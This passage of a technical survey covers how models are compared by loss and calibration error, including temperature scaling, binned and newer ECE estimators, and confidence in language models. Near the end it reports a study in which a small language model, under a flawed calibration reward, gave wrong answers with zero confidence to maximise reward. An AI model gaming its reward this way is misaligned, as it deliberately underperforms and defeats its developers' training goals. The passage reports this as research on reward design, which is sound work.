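| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 27.83% | 1.498 | 1.044 |

Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training. In each of the three pairs, the network with the higher NLL before scaling has the lower NLL afterwards, and it also makes fewer errors. Some of the gaps are small enough that another seed might change them. The CIFAR-10 networks differ in NLL by 0.073 before scaling but by only 0.003 afterwards.

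Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) warn of this problem in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, and recommend comparing models at their optimal temperatures. It is best to report NLL both before and after temperature scaling. The first matters to someone who will use the model's probabilities as they are, and the second to someone who has labelled examples and can recalibrate the model. If two models have equal NLL before scaling but not after, the one with the lower NLL after scaling is better at separating the classes but was worse calibrated.

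### Why the loss can rise while accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100, and cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to a tenth at epoch 250. The test error and the test loss (NLL) both dropped immediately. The loss then rose while the error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, so someone watching only the loss would have concluded that the network was getting worse.

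Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. It still makes errors on new examples, and each error adds more to the loss when the network is more confident. Consistent with this, the best temperature rose throughout training. Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks and networks with less weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) tended to be more overconfident, but they don't claim a causal link. Their networks are old, so their measurements don't show how well current models are calibrated.

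Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement errors that make up the loss by fitting a new temperature after every training epoch. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the total loss was lowest at yet another epoch. They removed weight decay to make the effect more visible, so the size of the gap isn't typical.

They also show mathematically why the two minima need not coincide. In a linear classifier for two classes with bell-shaped data, the direction of the weight vector determines the refinement error, and its length sets the confidence. The classifier is calibrated only when the length matches how well the direction separates the classes. Training does not guarantee this match when the direction is best. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this setting it removes the calibration error completely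 without changing the refinement error.

Developers commonly keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues instead propose keeping the one with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They tested this by training two network designs ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They applied temperature scaling to every final model, so only the rule for choosing the checkpoint differed.

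| Network and dataset | Test NLL, checkpoint with lowest loss | Test NLL, checkpoint with lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The new rule lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.008 around each average, and made almost no difference on SVHN. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed. The rule also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets in a collection of 196 tables of numbers and categories. Results were noisy on datasets with fewer than about 10,000 examples, where the validation set is too small to choose a checkpoint reliably.

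A comparison of two models can therefore depend on how their checkpoints were chosen. If one developer stopped at the lowest loss and another at the highest accuracy, their models may differ in calibration even if the training recipes were otherwise the same. In the experiments with tables, the lowest loss came earliest and the highest accuracy came late, on average.

### Matching by training time or by loss

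Researchers commonly compare training runs at the same epoch or at the same loss. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can change the conclusion. The paper compares optimizers, the rules that turn gradients (how fast the loss changes with each weight) into changes to the weights. Adam, a popular optimizer, takes relatively smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients were large. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of this adjustment from none to Adam's own setting, using an artificial classification task.

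The settings had similar losses on hard examples when the researchers compared them at similar training losses. At checkpoints with a training loss near 0.5, the 95th percentile of the test loss was about 0.90 at every setting. At the end of training, it was 0.91 without the adjustment and 3.32 with Adam's setting, but Adam's setting had also fitted the training data much more closely, with a training loss of 0.001 compared with 0.483.

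The training process still differed at these matched checkpoints. The ratio of update sizes for inputs that carried only noise to those for consistently informative inputs was nearly six times as large with Adam's setting as without the adjustment. Changing the learning rate barely affected this ratio at matched loss. Two runs can therefore have the same training loss and nearly the same spread of test losses while their optimizers distribute the updates differently. This experiment doesn't show that the difference would matter to a user.

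### Language models with the same pretraining loss

Other experiments found differences that would matter to a user. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained language models on simplified datasets for which they knew the lowest achievable loss. Models that all reached this loss performed differently on later tasks if they differed in size, training algorithm, or how long training continued after the loss had converged. Among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, tended to do better.

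Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, sought the same effect in models with up to 3 billion weights. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as web text, mathematics and code. Suppose that each source k has its own best weights θ(k), and that its loss grows with the squared distance from them:

loss on source k = c + (a/2) × (distance from θ(k))².

Training on K sources leads to the average of their best weights. If the best weights scatter around their centre with variance σ², the expected training loss is c + (a/2)σ²(1 − 1/K). The expected loss on a new source of the same kind is c + (a/2)σ²(1 + 1/K), which is higher by aσ²/K. If two models have the same training loss, the one with a higher c and a smaller σ² can therefore have a lower loss on new sources.

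Real loss functions aren't this simple, but the argument motivated Nexus. The method takes a small temporary step after each batch of data and computes the next gradient from the new position. After several batches, it passes the total movement to an ordinary optimizer as if it were a gradient. This favours weights at which different batches produce similar gradients. Chen and colleagues set the strength of the effect to the highest tested value that left the pretraining loss about the same.

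A 3-billion-weight model had a pretraining loss of 1.606 with the standard optimizer AdamW and 1.602 with Nexus. With Nexus, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, it rose from 44% to 59%, and the Nexus model solved more than 95% of the problems that the AdamW model solved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 29.6%.

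### How closely downstream results follow the loss

The same study also gives good evidence that downstream performance usually follows the loss. Among its AdamW models, average accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 15.4% to 37.1%, as the loss fell from 2.038 to 1.606. Between the two largest models, the loss fell by 0.108 and accuracy rose by 8.0 points, or about 0.74 points for each 0.01 of loss. The table applies this rough rate to four changes to the largest model.

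| Change | Fall in loss | Accuracy gain expected from the loss (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much training | 0.015 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | 0.080 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 0.029 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Nexus added to AdamW | 0.004 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

For the first three changes, the pretraining loss predicts the downstream gain fairly well. The match is especially close for Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. When Chen and colleagues plotted average benchmark loss against pretraining loss, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincided, so Muon's downstream gains were about what its lower pretraining loss would predict. Chen and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about optimizers of this type.

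Nexus is the exception, but a single gain of 3.2 points would be weak evidence, because Allen-Zhu found that a new seed alone can shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models about half this size. The case for a real effect is that average accuracy rose at all five model sizes tested, by 0.8 to 3.2 points, while the pretraining losses never differed by more than 0.008. Accuracy also rose with another learning-rate schedule, with longer training and with a public dataset.

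In one comparison, at an intermediate checkpoint, the AdamW model instead had the higher average accuracy, 41.4% against 39.9% for the Nexus model. After both models were fine-tuned on example answers, Nexus led by 2.0 points. Nexus's average loss on the benchmarks was about 0.03 lower both before and after fine-tuning, much as in the main experiment. Loss on a task may therefore be a steadier basis for comparison than accuracy.

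With both data mixtures, Nexus produced the larger gain on the kind of task that the training data covered less. With 10% mathematics in the training data, it improved GSM8k accuracy by 15 points and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.1. With 70% mathematics, it improved MMLU accuracy by 5.8 points, while GSM8k accuracy fell by one point. The pretraining loss weights each source by its share of the data, so even a large improvement on a rare source barely changes the total. However, with 70% mathematics, the loss on a separate collection of text from other sources was 0.010 higher with Nexus than without it.

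A lower pretraining loss is a good sign that downstream results will improve when the change is an ordinary one, such as more data or a faster optimizer. It is less reliable when a method is designed to steer training toward particular solutions among many with equally low loss. Measuring the loss separately on mathematics, code and other relevant sources would reveal some of the differences that the total loss averages away.

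### Differences that appear during further training

Models with similar test results may also respond differently to further training. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared three optimizers in a study of forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it learns a new task. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. Shampoo also takes into account how the gradients of different weights vary together.

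In their first experiment, the researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of the MNIST digit-recognition task, one after another. Each version had its pixels scrambled in a different order. For each of ten seeds, all three optimizers started from the same weights. The researchers tuned each optimizer's settings separately and used the test error to decide when to stop training on each version.

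At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three versions. Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to less forgetting, since early stopping had given each optimizer a chance to do well on each version. Shampoo's networks also had representations of lower effective rank, meaning the hidden layer's activations varied in fewer independent directions. They suggest that a task that uses fewer directions leaves more room for later tasks.

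The second experiment trained networks on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't solve the problem. The network trained with Shampoo also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its activations for different digits were less alike than the Adam network's.

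These experiments don't isolate the effect of the optimizer at equal loss. Stopping training based on test error doesn't ensure the networks had the same loss after each task, so part of the difference may come from how well they had learned each task. The networks were also tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues present the examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Lower rank occurred with less forgetting, but the experiments don't show that one caused the other.

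They do suggest a test for anyone who plans to fine-tune a model. Before treating two models as interchangeable, one can give both the same short period of further training and then measure their accuracy on the old and new tasks. Evaluating the original models would not show how much each will forget.

### Progress under a flat curve

A model can keep improving while its loss curve stays flat, if its calibration error rises as fast as its refinement error falls. Suppose a two-class model is right 85% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.85. Its NLL is 0.423. After more training, it is right 90% of the time but always has a confidence of 0.983, and its NLL is again 0.423. Temperature scaling reveals the improvement, because it lowers the second loss to 0.325 and leaves the first unchanged.

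Temperature scaling can't help when a model has learned parts of a solution that don't yet improve its answers, as can happen in sparse parity. In this task, the input is a long string of zeros and ones, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the digits at a few fixed positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. The network must learn which positions these are.

If there are six relevant digits, a network that has found the positions of only five can do no better than guess, because the sixth is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and decides the answer. At best, its accuracy is 50% and its NLL is ln 2, or 0.693, the same as if it had found none.

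Gradual progress on all six digits is almost as hard to see. Suppose that a network misreads each relevant digit with probability e, independently of the others, and then computes the parity without error. Its answer is correct whenever the number of misread digits is even, which has probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)⁶)/2.

The table gives the accuracy and the loss, assuming that the network's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

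| Digits read correctly | Accuracy on the task | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 75% | 50.8% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 63.1% | 0.658 |
| 95% | 76.6% | 0.544 |
| 99% | 94.3% | 0.219 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Going from 50% to 75% is half the way to reading every digit correctly, but lowers the loss by only about 0.0001. Going from 95% to 99% lowers it by 0.325. Even if the network's reading improved at a steady rate, the loss curve would show a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Two checkpoints on the plateau could have practically the same loss even though one was much closer to solving the task.

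Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks learning sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly, but the weights moved steadily towards the relevant digits during the plateau. The researchers could measure this because they knew which digits mattered. For a task with known intermediate steps, such as a long calculation, an evaluator can look for hidden progress by scoring each step separately. When nobody knows the steps, training both models for longer may be the only way to tell which was closer to a solution.

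## Measuring calibration error

Temperature scaling can correct a model's confidence, but someone comparing two models also needs to know how far off the confidence is and whether the error changes on other data. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which takes a few lines of code to compute but depends on the size of the test set and how the evaluator groups the predictions.

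### From predictions to a reliability diagram

Let a(p) be the accuracy of the answers with confidence p, which equals p in a calibrated model. Then

ECE = the average of |a(p) − p| over the model's answers.

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

Most networks rarely give exactly the same confidence twice, so one can't observe a(p) directly. The standard estimate groups answers with similar confidence:

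1. Record the confidence of each answer and whether it was correct.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually of equal width, and assign each answer to a bin by its confidence.
3. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the mean confidence and the accuracy.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example in which a model labels nine inputs as cat, dog or toad. With five bins of equal width, two are empty and the other three look like this:

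| Bin | Confidence of each answer | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63 (wrong), 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 (wrong) | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The estimate is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200)/9, or 0.104.

With ten bins, the estimate for the same nine answers is 0.176 if the answer at exactly 0.70 goes in the lower bin and 0.236 if it goes in the upper one. Splitting a bin can never lower the estimate, because positive and negative gaps that cancelled in the larger bin now count separately.

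A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence, since the centre of the bin is misleading when the answers cluster at one end. Error bars also help, because a bin with few answers can lie far from the diagonal by chance.

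A reliability diagram also shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not. Two X-ray classifiers can both have an ECE of 0.05 when one is overconfident and the other underconfident. If predictions below a fixed confidence threshold go to a doctor for review, the overconfident classifier would send too few cases and the underconfident one too many.

### Top-label, class-wise and full calibration

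The definition above, called top-label calibration, uses only the probability of the model's chosen answer. Pavlovic illustrates what this misses with a self-driving car that must decide whether an image shows a person, an animal or no creature. Suppose two models both give "no creature" a probability of 0.7, but one gives most of the remainder to "person" and the other to "animal". ECE treats the two predictions as identical, although the car should probably brake harder for one than for the other.

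Class-wise calibration is defined for each class separately. Of all the inputs to which the model gives a 10% probability of "person", 10% should show a person. One can compute a binned error for each class and average the results. But with 1,000 classes, nearly all predicted probabilities are close to zero, so the average can look small even for a badly calibrated model.

Full calibration requires all the predicted probabilities to be right together. For example, among all inputs that receive the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three classes must occur in those proportions. Full calibration implies both weaker kinds, but a class-wise calibrated model can still fail it, because errors can cancel between inputs that share a probability for one class but differ on the others. Full calibration is also the hardest to measure with bins, because the number of possible combinations of probabilities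 grows rapidly with the number of classes.

### The upward bias of the binned estimate

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. The accuracy in each bin differs from its expected value by chance, and the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive error. If B equally full bins share n answers with accuracy near p, the expected estimate for a calibrated model is roughly

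0.8 × √(p(1 − p)B/n).

The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always close to 90%.

| Equally full bins | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

A published ECE of 2.4 points may therefore not be evidence of miscalibration. It also isn't comparable to an ECE of 0.8 points from a larger test set, because the same model could produce both.

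Using the same test set and bins for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias depends on accuracy. In a bin of 100 answers from a calibrated model, the average gap between confidence and measured accuracy is about 4.0 points if half of the answers are correct, but only 0.7 points if 99% are. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) shows that this can reverse a conclusion. It compared image classifiers from one family that differed in size and pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost linearly related to the error rate, but the number of bins determined whether it rose or fell as the error rate increased.

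A simulation can show how much calibration error to expect from chance. It keeps the model's confidences and randomly marks each answer as correct with a probability equal to its confidence. The ECE of these simulated results is one that a perfectly calibrated model could get. Repeating the simulation a thousand times gives a range to compare with the real ECE. This procedure is a special case of what Lane calls consistency resampling.

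A paired bootstrap can give a confidence interval for the difference in ECE between two models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) resamples the test questions with replacement 1,000 times and computes the difference on each resample. The spread of these differences gives the interval, but the method doesn't remove the bias in the ECE estimates.

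### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains equal numbers of answers with confidence 0.81 and 0.89. Those at 0.81 are right 91% of the time, and those at 0.89 are right 79% of the time. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin's estimated error is zero, although every confidence in it is off by ten percentage points.

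More bins would separate the two groups but also increase the upward bias. Minderer and colleagues note that binning always lowers the estimate and the finite sample always raises it. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

No estimator of calibration error is accurate in every case. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a limit for the squared version of ECE, the average of (a(p) − p)², where a(p) is the accuracy at confidence p. Suppose all confidences are near 0.5 and no two are equal. If accuracy is 0.5 at every confidence, the squared error is about zero. If accuracy instead jumps erratically between 0 and 1 from one confidence value to the next, the squared error is about 0.25. A finite test set can look the same in both cases, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Estimating ECE therefore requires assuming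 that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence, which is reasonable for most models.

Other errors cancel even in the true ECE. If a classifier gives every diagnosis 80% confidence and is right for 95% of patients at one hospital and 65% at another of the same size, its ECE is zero. Lane describes a modified reliability diagram that splits each bin by features of the input to reveal such differences. When the relevant groups are known in advance, it is simpler to draw a separate reliability diagram for each.

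### Alternatives to equal-width bins

The simplest change is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers. Modern networks give most answers a high confidence, so equal-width bins can put most answers in the last one or two bins. Pavlovic reports that Roelofs and colleagues found a lower bias with equal-mass bins. They also proposed using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Errors can still cancel inside a bin, and when many answers have the same confidence, an equal-mass boundary has to divide them arbitrarily.

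Debiased estimates of calibration error subtract the amount expected from chance, which is easiest to do for squared error. In a bin of 100 answers from a calibrated model with confidence near 90%, the squared gap between accuracy and mean confidence averages 0.09/100, or 0.0009. Subtracting an estimate of this amount brings the average back to zero. The result can be negative for a well-calibrated model, and the correction doesn't prevent overconfidence and underconfidence from canceling out within a bin.

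Another approach is to replace ECE with a quantity that is easier to estimate. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a model gives everyone a probability of 0.500. The model is calibrated, so its ECE is zero. If the model instead gives 0.501 to everyone who has the disease and 0.499 to everyone else, each prediction moves by only 0.001, but the ECE jumps to 0.499, because everyone at 0.501 has the disease and nobody at 0.499 does.

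Błasiok and colleagues avoid such jumps by measuring the distance from calibration, which is the distance from a model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one. In this example, that distance is at most 0.001. The smooth ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran is a practical measure consistent with this distance. Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences and chooses the width of the averaging automatically, as Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-ECE*. However, the result can no longer be read simply as an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

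V-ECE itself keeps that meaning and needs no bins. It builds on the earlier result that calibration error is the most that relabelling a model's predictions can reduce the loss. For a single confidence value per answer, the procedure is:

1. Set aside part of the test data, and train a recalibrator on the rest to predict correctness from confidence. Berta and colleagues start with temperature scaling and use gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees, to correct what remains.
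2. For each answer in the part set aside, note whether the recalibrator would raise or lower the confidence.
3. Take correctness (1 or 0) minus confidence if it would raise the confidence, and confidence minus correctness if it would lower it.
4. Average these values, and repeat with other parts of the data set aside.

If a model has 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, a good recalibrator lowers the confidence, and the estimate averages 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. If the model is calibrated, the recalibrator's choices to raise or lower confidence are no better than guesses on new data, so the estimate averages zero. With 1,000 answers near 90% confidence, the estimate for a calibrated model is typically within about one percentage point of zero, whereas an estimate from ten equal-mass bins averages 2.4 points.

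A recalibrator that misses part of the pattern makes the estimate too low, so on average V-ECE gives a lower bound on the true error. Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on tasks with a known calibration error, built from the predictions of real classifiers. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes. Its main drawback is that the evaluator has to train a second model.

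Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates calibration error without bins or a second model. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts confidence from correctness for each answer, multiplies each difference by the next one, and averages the products. In a calibrated model, neighbouring differences are independent with a mean of zero, so the products average to zero. If confidence is ten percentage points too high everywhere, the differences average −0.1 and the products average 0.01, which is the squared ECE. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls only slightly short when accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

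Estimates of rankECE are noisy. For a calibrated model near 90% confidence, the standard deviation of rankECE with 10,000 answers is 0.0009, as large as the signal from a three-percentage-point error at every confidence level. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy would easily detect the same error, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. It makes sense to check this overall difference first, then use the newer estimators to look for overconfidence at some levels that cancels out underconfidence at others.

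### Why ECE cannot rank models by itself

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence, on a dataset where seven of ten images show cats. Any model would have the same problem if each of its confidences were replaced with its overall accuracy.

AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. NLL and the Brier score depend on both calibration and separation, so either can support comparisons that ECE alone can't.

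Minderer and colleagues also tested how much a difference in ECE matters for decisions. They compared two image classifiers in a setting where a system can withhold an uncertain prediction for a fixed penalty. The larger network's error rate was eight points lower, while the smaller network's ECE was 0.9 points lower. As long as the system withheld no more than about 70% of its predictions, the more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every penalty value they tried. They found the same for the other model families, though they caution that real penalties can be more complicated. A difference of about one point in ECE should rarely outweigh a large difference in accuracy, but it can matter between equally accurate models.

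### Calibration on changed data

Calibration depends on the data as well as the model. A calibrated model becomes overconfident if its accuracy falls on images from a new camera but its confidence doesn't. According to Minderer and colleagues, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate under distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues also found that a method that improves calibration on ordinary test data doesn't necessarily improve it on shifted data.

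Minderer and colleagues then examined 180 image models from 16 families. ECE generally rose as they added stronger blur, pixelation and other corruptions to the ImageNet test images, but it rose more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two newer designs that use no convolutions. On ordinary images, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family, but on heavily corrupted images they were better calibrated in most families. More pretraining data had little effect. After temperature scaling, one network had an ECE of 0.0185 when pretrained on about 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with about 13 million and 0.0185 with about 300 million.

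Minderer and colleagues compared network designs and found that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary images also had the best combination on several naturally shifted datasets. Ovadia and colleagues reported results that seem to conflict with this, but they compared calibration methods. An ordinary test set can therefore be a fair guide to which of two designs will stay calibrated under shift, even if it is a poor guide to which recalibration method will.

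In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts. For example, they trained mammography models on images from one scanner and tested them on images from five others. They tried five ways of training and ten ways of recalibrating a finished model.

Roschewitz and colleagues got the best recalibration for shifted data by adding photographs of textures, which were unrelated to the task, to the calibration set. They added about a tenth as many images as the set already contained and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. With these images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well on shifted data as a newer method designed for such data.

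However, calibration on ordinary test data often got worse. With temperature scaling, this happens because the texture images raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. Lower confidence improves calibration where the model is overconfident but worsens it where confidence was already right. A team comparing two recalibrated models by ECE on the ordinary test set could therefore pick the one that does worse after deployment.

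The training method also affected calibration, but mostly in models that were not recalibrated. Combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two techniques that discourage extreme probabilities, gave the lowest ECE on shifted data for seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, the ECE was half that of standard training. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat the standard one.

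Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted data. Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration further. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked best, and adding the texture images often made the averaged predictions less well calibrated.

Two models with equal ECE on the ordinary test set can still diverge under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained retinal-image networks that differed only in their random seed and found this divergence on images from a new type of camera.

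### Three kinds of confidence in language models

People call several different numbers a language model's confidence. The first is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The second is the agreement among several answers sampled for the same question. The third is a confidence that the model writes out, such as "90%". In a variant of the first, called P(True), the evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct and takes the probability of the token "true".

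These numbers can differ widely for the same model. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of three chat models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Model | Token probabilities | P(True) | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
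| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Llama is better calibrated than Qwen by token probabilities but worse by P(True). The method with the lowest calibration error also depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, another factual test, Llama's ECE was 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.27 with stated confidence. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the figures were 0.11 and 0.20. A comparison of two language models should measure the kind of confidence that users or software will see.

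### Stated confidences that cluster at 90, 95 and 100

Calibration error is especially hard to estimate with bins when models state their confidence, because they use few distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct.

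When so many answers have the same few confidence values, moving a bin boundary can move a large share of them into a different bin. The answers and stated confidences stayed the same, but Dai and Wang's estimates on MMLU changed as follows.

| Model | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
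| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |

Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins raised the estimated calibration error of both GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick by about a quarter, and GPT-5.2's highest estimate is twice its lowest. GPT-5.2 had a lower estimate than Maverick with every type of bin, but its highest estimate is above Maverick's lowest, so comparing published results that used different bins could reverse their order.

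The choice of bins can also affect whether a change looks like an improvement. Dai and Wang recommend asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20, which lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins. With equal-mass bins, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Maverick's results follow the same pattern, so most of the apparent gain in ECE depends on the type of bin. Dai and Wang also support the shorter scale with a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which improved for all the models.

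With so few distinct confidence values, there is little need for bins. One can compute accuracy separately for answers given a confidence of 95, those given 90, and so on. The result then doesn't depend on bin boundaries, though rare values still add some upward bias.

### Before and after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained base model into a chat model through post-training, which includes instruction tuning on example conversations and often reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They ran each tuned model once with plain text and once with the chat template, the format that marks who is speaking. The table shows ECE in percentage points, calculated from token probabilities.

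| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Accuracy improved for every model, by 1.5 to 8.7 points from the base model to the chat template, while ECE rose by 15.8 points on average. Most of the increase in ECE came from the tuning itself. The ECE here uses the probabilities of all four options for each question, unlike top-label ECE, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the other ECE values above.

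Prompt format mattered even more when the researchers asked tuned models to rate an answer. The models gave higher ratings when the prompt presented an answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". Two models are therefore comparable only if the evaluator asks both for confidence in the same way.

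In BaseCal, Tan, Yang and colleagues kept the answers of the three chat models but calculated the token probabilities with the corresponding base models. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo. Because the answers were the same, the improvement came entirely from the probabilities. On Natural Questions, the ECE improved but remained between 0.23 and 0.32.

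Post-training doesn't have to cause overconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the role of the reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained small language models to give an answer and a stated confidence c. A reward for correct answers alone left the models overconfident, since nothing in it depended on c. A better reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

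- 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and its value there is p². The expected reward therefore rises both when the model states the right confidence and when it is correct more often. A model with 3 billion weights trained with this reward was well calibrated on a set of maths problems, and its accuracy was within about one point of what it reached when rewarded for correctness alone.

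Without the extra point for a correct answer, the highest expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model did this in the experiments, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

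Keeping the point for a correct answer but doubling the penalty caused a less obvious failure, because a deliberate error then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below one half. On the hardest questions of one dataset, accuracy was 21% with the reward for correctness alone and 10% with the doubled penalty.

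## Measuring how often two models disagree

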